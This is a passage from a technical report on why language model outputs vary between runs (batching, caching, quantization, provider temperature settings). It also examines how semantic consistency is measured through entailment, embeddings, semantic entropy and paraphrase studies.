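With caching on, the same model often took a different course than it did with caching off. The effect was more common under quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. In one ordering of the tasks, Qwen2.5-7B on the engine llama.cpp took a different course on 36.2% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. Over ten random orderings, the averages were 37.4% and 82.5%.

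Caching typically changed the gap between the top two logits by 0.16 with 4-bit weights, compared with 0.028 with 16-bit weights. But close decisions were hardly more common with 4-bit weights. At both precisions, the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other at about 0.6% of tokens.

A further test converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which barely changed their values but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. The share of tasks that took a different course fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. So most of the extra variation came from llama.cpp's arithmetic for 4-bit weights, and another inference engine might behave quite differently.

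The same study recorded how the chance of a flip depended on the gap. These are the counts for the 4-bit model:

| Gap between the top two logits | Tokens | Flipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| over 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

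Almost nine in ten tokens had a gap above 3, and none of them flipped. The flips all came from the remaining tokens, but a single flip was enough to change an agent's next step and therefore all the input it received afterwards.

Cached serving, like batched serving, was deterministic only in a limited sense. The cached outputs repeated exactly when the experimenter restored the cache to the same state before each run, but otherwise they depended on what the server had processed before. llama.cpp also keeps a second cache of whole conversations, which is on by default. Two identical consecutive runs differed on 31 of the 80 tasks with this cache on, and on 1 with it off. On vLLM, restarting the server before each run gave no differences, while two sessions without a restart gave 7 and 22. The experiment shows that the models' steps changed, but they solved too few tasks in any configuration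 to show whether their success rate changed.

### Making the server repeat itself, and what it costs

The direct remedy is to make every sum run in the same order at every load. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on its position in the batch or on the other requests there. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three kinds of operation in a language model that involve long sums. For attention, the lab fixed the size of the parts each sum is split into, rather than their number. A sum over 1,000 items always divides into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

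The kernels are slower because they omit some of the optimizations that keep every core busy. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from a small model on one GPU. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, also from September 2025, describes how SGLang's developers built on the lab's kernels. Xin and colleagues later tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, and their own system, Detent, on four GPUs with traffic closer to that of a real service.

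| Measured by | System | Time relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, first version | 2.1 times (55 seconds against 26) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, improved attention kernel | 1.6 times (42 seconds against 26) |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 1.34 times on average |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang and vLLM | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

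These figures aren't directly comparable. LMSYS switched off prefix caching for its speed tests and used one GPU, so its results leave out some of the overhead a busy service would face. The highest ratios in Xin and colleagues' tests came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. When each system ran within its own capacity, the deterministic modes in two of the difficult cases still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

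Gond and colleagues found that the usual approach also slows down requests that don't need deterministic output. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels, and the total fell to about 415.

Several teams have since looked for methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues' system generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't require determinism skip the check. *CoRun* keeps the fast kernels and pads batches to a constant size, so the kernels always compute in the same way. Detent also keeps fast kernels, but fixes the few values through which the batch affects which kernel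 is chosen. An operator has to tune those values to the expected traffic. When Xin and colleagues tested values that didn't match the traffic, a model took 4.17 times as long in the worst case as it did with the right values.

In January 2026 Gond and colleagues wrote that deterministic serving was "largely confined to debugging and verification", and LMSYS had recommended its own deterministic mode mainly for such purposes. There are signs of wider use since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company's technical report on its model, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and serving, "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek used them mainly to make the arithmetic in training and in use agree exactly. A mismatch can ruin training in which a model learns from its own replies. In one test of such training by Xin and colleagues, training collapsed with the default kernels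 and stayed stable with Detent. DeepSeek's use of these kernels does not by itself guarantee that its customers will get identical text.

Anyone who runs an open model can turn on a similar mode in vLLM, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature and warns that it may reduce speed. vLLM's developers have tested the mode on several models, including GPT-OSS-120B, which was so inconsistent in Khatchadourian and Franco's experiment. It is unclear whether batching caused that inconsistency.

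Batch invariance removes only the effect of load. Different kinds of chip can still produce different results, so it would not by itself have prevented the 30 label changes when Suzuki moved a system to an H100. Software updates can matter too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* found that major updates to kernel libraries changed a model's internal numbers by 1 to 5%, while minor firmware differences had no effect. Sampling at higher temperatures with a fixed seed needs separate handling. In SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded replies changed in all 20 of Xin and colleagues' tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

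### What providers promise

Providers describe temperature 0 in conflicting ways. Anthropic warns in its developer reference that even at 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". Cohere says on its help page *Temperature* that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". If Cohere batches requests and uses ordinary kernels, as most services do, this can't always be true. Cohere also promises the same tokens for the same seed, but adds that "under-the-hood updates to the model" may invalidate the seed. OpenAI's phrase "mostly consistent" is closer to Anthropic's wording.

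Many current models don't let the user choose temperature 0, so the question no longer arises for them. Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted the setting in Suzuki's tests, but its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject any request that includes a temperature, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The restriction started with larger models. Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a software library for building AI applications, treats the setting as unsupported for Claude Opus from version 4.7 and Claude Sonnet from version 5.0.

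OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* states that the service will ignore a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7, as happened with OpenAI's reasoning models. Because the request isn't rejected, the developer gets no warning that the setting has no effect.

### Lost settings, updates and faults

Software between the developer and the model can also drop the temperature setting. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in a library for building agents. The library was meant to pass on any temperature the developer had set, but it treated 0 as unset. Requests for temperature 0 therefore ran at the default, which is close to 1, while a request for 0.1 would have gone through correctly. Agno fixed the bug in May 2026.

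Providers also change models that are already in use. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. On Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing if a request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. This suggests that the watermark affects which tokens are chosen. If so, it could change the text a prompt produces even though the model's name stays the same. Customers may never hear about other changes, such as a new kernel or a different number of GPUs.

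Finally, a server can malfunction. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites two reports from vLLM users about prefix caching. In one, a model's accuracy fell from about 78% to 60%. In the other, the same request returned different text depending on whether it used the cache, but only on AMD chips. The paper also presents its own finding that llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place.

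Rounding differences tend to turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so a loss of 18 points more likely comes from a software fault. A user who sees only one changed reply cannot tell which of the two caused it.

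## Semantic consistency: what counts as the same meaning

A model is semantically consistent if its answers carry the same meaning, even when the wording differs. If the hospital's model writes "Moderate risk" in one run and "The risk is moderate" in the next, the anaesthetist learns the same thing from both.

Semantic consistency has two forms. Consistency across repeats means that a model's answers keep the same meaning when someone sends the identical prompt several times. Consistency across wordings means that they keep the same meaning when someone rephrases the question, for example from "How likely is this patient to vomit after surgery?" to "Rate the risk of postoperative vomiting." Measuring either form requires a way to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, which is much harder than checking whether they are identical.

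### Sameness depends on the task

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treat sameness of meaning as an equivalence relation. Every answer means the same as itself. If A means the same as B, then B means the same as A. If A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. These rules make it possible to sort any set of answers into separate groups, one for each meaning. They also interpret each answer together with its question, because "Paris" alone makes no claim, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

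Whether two answers count as the same depends on how they will be used as well as on the question. "A low daily dose of aspirin" and "75 mg of aspirin a day" could pass as the same answer in a chat about preventing a second heart attack, but not on a prescription, because a pharmacist can't dispense "a low dose". Anyone who reports that a model is semantically consistent therefore has to say which differences count, and ideally decide this before looking at the answers.

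Entailment helps to sort out the difficult cases. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true, and two texts with the same meaning entail each other. These four invented pairs each differ in a small way:

| Answer A | Answer B | A entails B? | B entails A? | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Queens | Born in New York City | yes | no | no |
| Take 5 mg | Take 50 mg | no | no | yes |
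| Take it with food | Do not take it with food | no | no | yes |
| Take ibuprofen, but not if you have a stomach ulcer | Take ibuprofen, but not if you have kidney disease | no | no | no |

The replies about Richard Feynman first diverge at the wording in the top row. Either birthplace would do in a short biography, but only "Queens" is correct on a form that asks for the borough. The doses differ by one character and a factor of ten, and the added "not" reverses an instruction, so both pairs are inconsistent for almost any purpose. The ibuprofen answers are harder to classify. They recommend the same drug and don't contradict each other, and a healthy reader could follow either, but only one includes a warning for patients with kidney disease.

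### Extracted answers and two-way entailment

The simplest method is to extract the part that matters, such as the risk rating, and compare only that, as Atil and colleagues did with multiple-choice letters. This works well when the task has a short list of possible answers. Its typical error is missing differences in the rest of the answer. For example, the two ibuprofen answers match if a program extracts only the drug's name.

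Two-way entailment compares whole answers. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For each pair of answers, they attached the question to both and ran the classifier in each direction, counting the answers as equivalent only if both results were "entailment". They checked 300 answers by hand and found the method 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage.

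The typical error here is to treat answers as different in meaning because of a detail that doesn't matter. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the semantic entropy method counted two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

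For short factual claims, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule "Queens" matches "New York City", but the doses, the food instructions and the ibuprofen answers still don't match.

The looser rule is not an equivalence relation, though. Suppose three runs give "Queens", "New York City" and "Manhattan" as the birthplace. "New York City" matches both others, but "Queens" and "Manhattan" contradict each other. The grouping procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so the number of groups can depend on the order of the answers. If "New York City" comes first, there is one group, because both others match it. If "Queens" comes first, there are two, because "Manhattan" doesn't match it. Even the strict rule can have this problem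 in practice, since a classifier that makes mistakes won't always be consistent across three answers. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (2025) notes that Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged the effect of comparison order, and proposes a different measure of variation.

Long answers are also hard to compare because two reports can agree on nine points and differ on the tenth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore checked long answers one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The program then checked whether the new answers agreed with one another and with the original claim. Most of the procedure's errors came from poorly targeted questions.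 The same approach could compare two of the hospital's reports claim by claim, but it would need many more model calls.

### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can also compare two answers when prompted, and is then usually called a judge. Farquhar and colleagues tried this alongside DeBERTa and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. They gave it the question and both answers and asked whether the first "semantically entail[s]" the second.

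The advantage of a judge is that the instructions can fit the task. A prompt for prescriptions could specify that any change in drug, dose, timing or warning counts as a difference and that phrasing doesn't. The corresponding weakness is that a vague prompt leaves the standard open. Asked only whether two answers "mean the same", a judge might accept the ibuprofen pair in one comparison and reject a similar pair in the next. (The judge is itself a language model, so its verdict on a single pair can also vary between runs.)

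Farquhar and colleagues also used GPT-4 with a very similar prompt to decide whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer. This measures correctness rather than consistency, which requires comparing a model's answers with one another. A claim that "the judge found 95% agreement" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer states what the answers were compared with.

### Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings

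A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar content. Treating each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, one can measure how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

`cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)`

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. It is quick to compute for thousands of answers and gives a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no.

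Its typical error is to give high scores to texts that discuss the same subject but disagree. Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposite statements tend to appear in similar surroundings. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared three sentences with "Global warming is real." They used MPNet, a popular embedding model, and a version of it that they had trained further on negated and hedged sentences:

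| What the sentence claims about global warming | MPNet | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| It is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence for it is too thin | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| It is certainly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet scored the contradiction higher than the sentence that agreed. On a search test with pairs of contrasting queries, each with a different correct document, it got both queries right in only 8.1% of pairs, compared with 25% for random ranking. A model that ignores the negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, so it can't get both right. The retrained version reached 40.6%, but its average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

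Other embedding models have the same weakness. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence about a polar bear study with a close paraphrase and with its negation, and most of the general-purpose models did not give the paraphrase a much higher similarity score than the negation. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports that the model GTE-large also scored a reference answer as very similar to its negation.

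Embedding models also often fail to tell a right number from a wrong one. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?" the answers gave Alice a stake of 20% or 5%. A model was correct if its embedding of the question was closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. Average accuracy across 13 models and several number formats was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. MPNet got 51.5% on the basic version. The best single result was 74.2%, from a newer and larger model on numbers such as 0.8.

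This test suggests that these embeddings hold little usable information about the size of a number, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that a dose stayed the same. However, the test is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, because the model also has to relate each number to a threshold. It also doesn't show how similar "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" would score.

### Semantic entropy

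Once a program has sorted answers into groups, it still needs a way to express how much the meaning varies. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes, and semantic entropy applies it to meanings instead of strings:

`SE = − sum over groups c of p(c) × ln p(c)`

Here p(c) is the probability of getting an answer from group c, and ln is the natural logarithm. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or about 0.94. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so they form one group with a combined probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy is 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. It would be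 0 if every answer meant Paris.

Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues proposed a version that uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead. If nine of ten answers mean Paris and one means London, the result is again 0.33.

Both teams wanted to find answers that were likely to be wrong. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.83 for trivia answers from Kuhn and colleagues' largest model, which had 30 billion parameters. The model's ten answers to a question fell into an average of 3.89 groups when it got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Across Farquhar and colleagues' 30 combinations of models and tasks, the average score was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary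 entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C (the correct target) in some runs and KRAS G12D in others. A model that had learned the wrong target would give it every time, and its semantic entropy would be 0. The method also needs answers sampled at a temperature above 0, because ten identical greedy replies have an entropy of 0 whether the model is confident or close to undecided.

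Semantic entropy did much worse in a test on newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026) applied it to seven sets of 30 to 200 questions. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the standard version scored between 0.48 and 0.62, which on several of the sets is no better than guessing. The main reason was that a model's wrong answers to a question often all fell into a single group, which makes the entropy 0. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the set.

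Current models may well make more of their mistakes consistently than 2023 models did. However, Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by cosine similarity, with cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.95, rather than by entailment. Embeddings can rate two sentences as similar even when they differ in a number or a negation, so some of those single groups probably contained answers that disagreed. The highest figure, 99%, came from summaries of financial texts with easily confused entities.

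Another measure in the same tests, which used the exact similarities between answers instead of sorting them into groups, supports this explanation. On GPT-5.4 it scored 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on reading handwritten cheques, where standard semantic entropy scored 0.492 and 0.500. The answers must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping had hidden. The advantage wasn't general, since the same measure scored only 0.468 and 0.581 on the older GPT-4.1-mini. The results are a fair test of semantic entropy with embedding-based groups, but they don't show how well the original entailment method would do on GPT-5.4.

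### The bird-flu study and its scores

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek's study of bird-flu answers relies entirely on cosine similarity and extends a method from Shyr, Ren and colleagues' *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* (2025). Shyr and colleagues collected 912,000 answers to 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, using three models, five prompts and 100 runs of each combination. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning and how concentrated the model's token probabilities were as it wrote them.

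The smallest of the three models, Llama 3.2-1B, gave the most similar answers across prompts. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a small model may adapt less to the details of each prompt. Another possible explanation is that a weak model writes vague answers that resemble one another. ChatGPT-4's similarity scores on the exam questions were generally no higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones.

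Dalla Pria and colleagues took their 15 questions, such as whether cooked meat from infected poultry is safe to eat, from public Reddit discussions. Each of the five rewordings asked for a particular style of reasoning, such as thinking step by step, comparing possible explanations or updating a prior belief. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered every version 30 times, producing 5,400 answers in total.

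For repeats of one prompt, the score starts from the average similarity over all 435 pairs of the 30 answers, where e_r and e_s are the embeddings of answers r and s:

`S = average of cos(e_r, e_s) over all pairs`

`score = (S + 1) / 2`

The second line converts the range from −1 to 1 into a range from 0 to 1. For the five reasoning styles, the method first averages the 30 embeddings for each style and then compares the five averages in the same way. The mean scores were all between 0.93 and 0.97. The original cosines, which can be recovered by reversing the conversion, are lower:

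| Model | Same prompt: score (cosine) | Five reasoning styles: score (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 (0.864) | 0.962 (0.924) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.968 (0.936) | 0.966 (0.932) |

Dalla Pria and colleagues conclude that both models are "semantically stable sources" on these questions, but the scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. Two unrelated texts with a cosine of 0 would score 0.5, so the lower half of the scale is almost unused. All the answers to one question also discuss the same virus, which raises their similarity even when their conclusions differ. The study's main embedding model was MPNet, the same model that gave the contradictory sentences "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" a cosine of 0.81, which is equivalent to 0.905 on the converted scale.

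Averaging can also hide a minority of contradictory answers. Suppose 27 of 30 answers say that cooked poultry is safe and 3 say that it isn't. Only 81 of the 435 pairs then disagree. If agreeing pairs had a cosine of 0.90 and disagreeing pairs 0.81, the score would be 0.883, compared with 0.900 if all 30 agreed. The score would drop by less than 0.02 even though one reader in ten would get the opposite advice. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but its scores can't rule it out.

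Dalla Pria and colleagues may have removed relevant text when they deleted stopwords, common words such as "the", before computing the embeddings. They don't name the list they used, but some lists contain negations. The standard English list from Snowball, a project that develops text-processing tools, includes "no", "nor" and "not". With that list, "cooked poultry is not safe" and "cooked poultry is safe" both become "cooked poultry safe". The team also ran the analysis with the stopwords left in, and GPT-5 still scored higher across reasoning styles than across repeats in most configurations.

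The other step may have cut off long answers. By default, this version of MPNet ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces, as a developer confirmed in the Hugging Face thread *max model size / max seq length*. The bird-flu answers averaged between 827 and 2,580 tokens, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The count for GPT-5 may include reasoning that users don't see, and deleting stopwords shortens the text, but many answers were probably still over the limit. Dalla Pria and colleagues don't mention splitting the answers. If they kept the default, a caveat or a changed conclusion near the end of an answer would often have had no effect on the score.

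The analysis was first run with MPNet, then repeated with three other embedding models. Agreement among the four ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, so the results don't depend on MPNet alone. This agreement is less reassuring if the models share a weakness, such as poor handling of negation.

The comparison across reasoning styles needs a different baseline, because averaging 30 embeddings removes most of the random variation. If s is the average cosine between single answers, and the style of the prompt made no difference at all, two such averages would have an expected cosine of about

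`s / (1/30 + 29s/30)`

With GPT-5's value of 0.864 for s, this gives 0.995, or a score of 0.997. The reported score was lower, at 0.962, so the style of the prompt did change the answers, and 0.962 doesn't show that the wording hardly mattered. Some change is expected, since a prompt asking for historical cases should get different material from one asking about biological mechanisms.

Dalla Pria and colleagues state that they did not test whether the answers were correct. It is also still unclear whether the answers contradicted one another, but reading them directly could settle that. For both models, the question "Is H5N1 transmission from one person to another possible?" had the lowest score across reasoning styles. Each model answered it 180 times, so a reader could sort the answers into "yes", "yes, but rarely" and "no" in an afternoon. The raw answers aren't public because of the providers'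 terms of service, but researchers can ask the team for access.

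## Whether either property implies the other

Output reproducibility guarantees semantic consistency only when a model returns exactly the same text for the same prompt every time. Otherwise, a good result on one property is weak evidence about the other.

### Identical text on one prompt

Suppose the hospital ran its system on fixed hardware with batch-invariant kernels, so that every run on one patient's record produced the same report down to the last character. An anaesthetist would learn the same thing from every copy. Perfect output reproducibility therefore does imply consistency across repeats, though it doesn't make the repeated answer right. (There is a small exception for text whose meaning depends on when someone reads it. "Surgery is tomorrow" refers to different days on Monday and Tuesday.)

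This implication holds only if the text will keep repeating, which a series of matching replies doesn't prove. A model that departs from its usual text in one run out of ten would still produce 20 matching replies in a row about 12% of the time.

### The same question in other words

A reworded question is a different input, so the model computes new logits for it. A deterministic system could rate a patient's risk "low" every time someone asks "How likely is this patient to vomit after surgery?" and "moderate" every time someone writes "Rate the risk of postoperative vomiting." The output for each prompt would be perfectly reproducible, but the two ratings would contradict each other.

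Identical answers to differently worded questions don't guarantee consistency either. Answering "Yes" to both "Is it safe to operate?" and "Is it dangerous to operate?" is a contradiction.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a question's wording matters. The study tested 13 models, all using greedy decoding, on samples from four question sets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, some with a new sentence structure and some in a new tone, such as formal or casual. For the two factual sets, a panel of four judge models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted.

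On SimpleQA, the overall score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed, but many of its individual answers did:

| Measure | Questions it counts | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | correct in the original wording | 38.3% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | "correct" is the most common label across wordings | 38.4% |
| Mismatch rate | the original wording's label differs from the most common one | 13.9% |
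| Conflicting sets | the wordings produced at least two different labels | 29.7% |
| A_any | correct in at least one wording | 49.2% |
| A_strict | correct in every wording | 25.0% |

(A separate breakdown in the same paper implies that about 39% of the sets had conflicting labels, so 29.7% is the more cautious figure.)

The score stayed level because gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in their original wording. The majority vote turned about 45 of these into failures and about 46 of the others into successes. About 54 more questions moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which does not affect accuracy.

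Faghih and colleagues call the difference between A_any and A_strict the reliability gap. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, it was 24.2 percentage points. They interpret A_any as knowledge that the model has but may fail to retrieve, and A_strict as knowledge that it retrieves regardless of wording. Adding wordings can never raise A_strict, just as adding runs can never raise total agreement, and it can never lower A_any.

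Retrieving the extra knowledge is difficult in practice. Telling models to paraphrase each question before answering raised GPT-4.1's share of correct answers on part of SimpleQA from 39.4% to 41.8%, and GPT-3.5's from 9.2% to 12.3%. But GPT-3.5's share of wrong answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far fewer questions.

The labels record only whether an answer is correct. If a model dates a bridge to 1931 under one wording of a question and 1935 under another, and both dates are wrong, the labels match even though the answers differ. On MATH-500, Llama-3 8B's answers to two wordings of a problem had different labels 11% of the time but gave different numbers 45% of the time. For GPT-4.1, which made few mistakes, the figures were 3% and 5%. Flip rates based on correctness can therefore greatly underestimate how often a weak model's answers change in meaning.

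*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found a similar pattern in four AI systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, depending on the system. A pathologist who checked only the accuracy score would not have known that a colleague could get a different answer for the same slide by phrasing the question differently.

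### Whether the paraphrases or the server caused the changes

A careless paraphrase can change the meaning of a question, so a different answer may be correct. To prevent this, Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that GPT-4.1-mini judged to differ in meaning from the original or that failed a two-way entailment test. Five people then compared about 1,250 paraphrases with the originals. They agreed with the automatic checks in 92.4% of cases on GSM8K, 94.6% on MATH-500, 96.9% on SimpleQA and 98.0% on TruthfulQA.

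These percentages are high for single paraphrases, but a whole set is more likely to contain an error. If 3% of paraphrases changed the meaning, about 22% of sets of eight would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. One faulty paraphrase can make a set count as conflicting and lower A_strict, so both figures may partly reflect faulty paraphrases. The mismatch rate is less affected because one odd answer rarely changes the majority answer.

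The team also repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter that also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, while Llama-3 8B's fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faulty paraphrases therefore probably explain a good part of the stronger models' mismatch rates on this set, but very little of the weaker model's.

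Server variation is another possible cause, since rounding can change a greedy answer even when the prompt stays the same. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by the same team, tested this. When a model answered one wording twice with greedy decoding, one answer was right and the other wrong in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. With two different wordings, this happened in up to 16.4% of cases. The repeated runs used a separate sample of questions, so the comparison is approximate.

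A more closely controlled comparison used the same questions and a temperature of 0.7 for both measurements. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to two wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than answers from two runs of the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across runs. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, which left little room for its correctness to vary.

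The team then compared asking each question five times in one wording with asking it once in each of five wordings. The share of questions with five correct answers was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when the wording varied. Testing a model by repeating one prompt therefore overestimates how reliable it will seem to people who phrase the same question differently.

### Larger and newer models

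It is reasonable to expect stronger models to handle rewording better, and in general they do. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, with and without a long chain of reasoning. These are the mismatch rates for the smallest and largest:

| Questions | 0.6B | 32B | 32B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 21.9% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| GSM8K | 17.7% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
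| MATH-500 | 23.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| SimpleQA | 9.1% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

SimpleQA is the exception because the smallest model declined to answer about 90% of its questions, and a model that nearly always declines is very consistent. Without reasoning, the largest model attempted 72% of the questions but got only about 4% right, so the label for its response to a given question could often switch between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

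Reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the follow-up by Faghih and colleagues, turning on reasoning for the six Qwen-3 models raised the average share of GSM8K problems solved in every wording from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, that share fell from 51.6% to 40.6%, although accuracy fell by only 3.0 points.

The newest model in either study was GPT-5.4-Mini. Results for the leading models of late 2026 come from different kinds of test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models attempted 25 engineering problems three times each, with the same wording each time. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 (96%) at least once but only 16 (64%) in all three runs. These percentages are equivalent to A_any and A_strict, but measured across repeats instead of wordings.

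The same experiment included 30 problems that were impossible to solve as stated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later run. These results come from one model on a small set of problems, but they show that a recent model can vary greatly between runs in how often it notices that a problem can't be solved.

Recent models also differ widely in how consistently they answer a repeated prompt. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports on models that predicted how particular people would answer survey questions. Each prompt had ten runs at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on two questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77.

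*AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet and scored its novelty. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings of the prompt, with ten replies to each reworded version. This is weak evidence about how wording affects factual answers, because the task was creative and the prompts weren't strictly equivalent. For example, only one prompt said that the creature had "evolved" on its planet.

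These results suggest that stronger models are usually more consistent, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect record shows that variation can disappear on some tasks. None comes from testing a leading late-2026 model on carefully checked paraphrases of factual questions, so they can't show how much wording still affects such a model's answers.

### Different text with the same meaning

A model can be semantically consistent without being reproducible, because there are many ways to express the same thing. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was fully correct by the study's checks. The versions differed in variable names, comments and organisation. Passing the same checks doesn't prove that two programs behave identically on every input, but a user would probably have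 accepted any of these versions.

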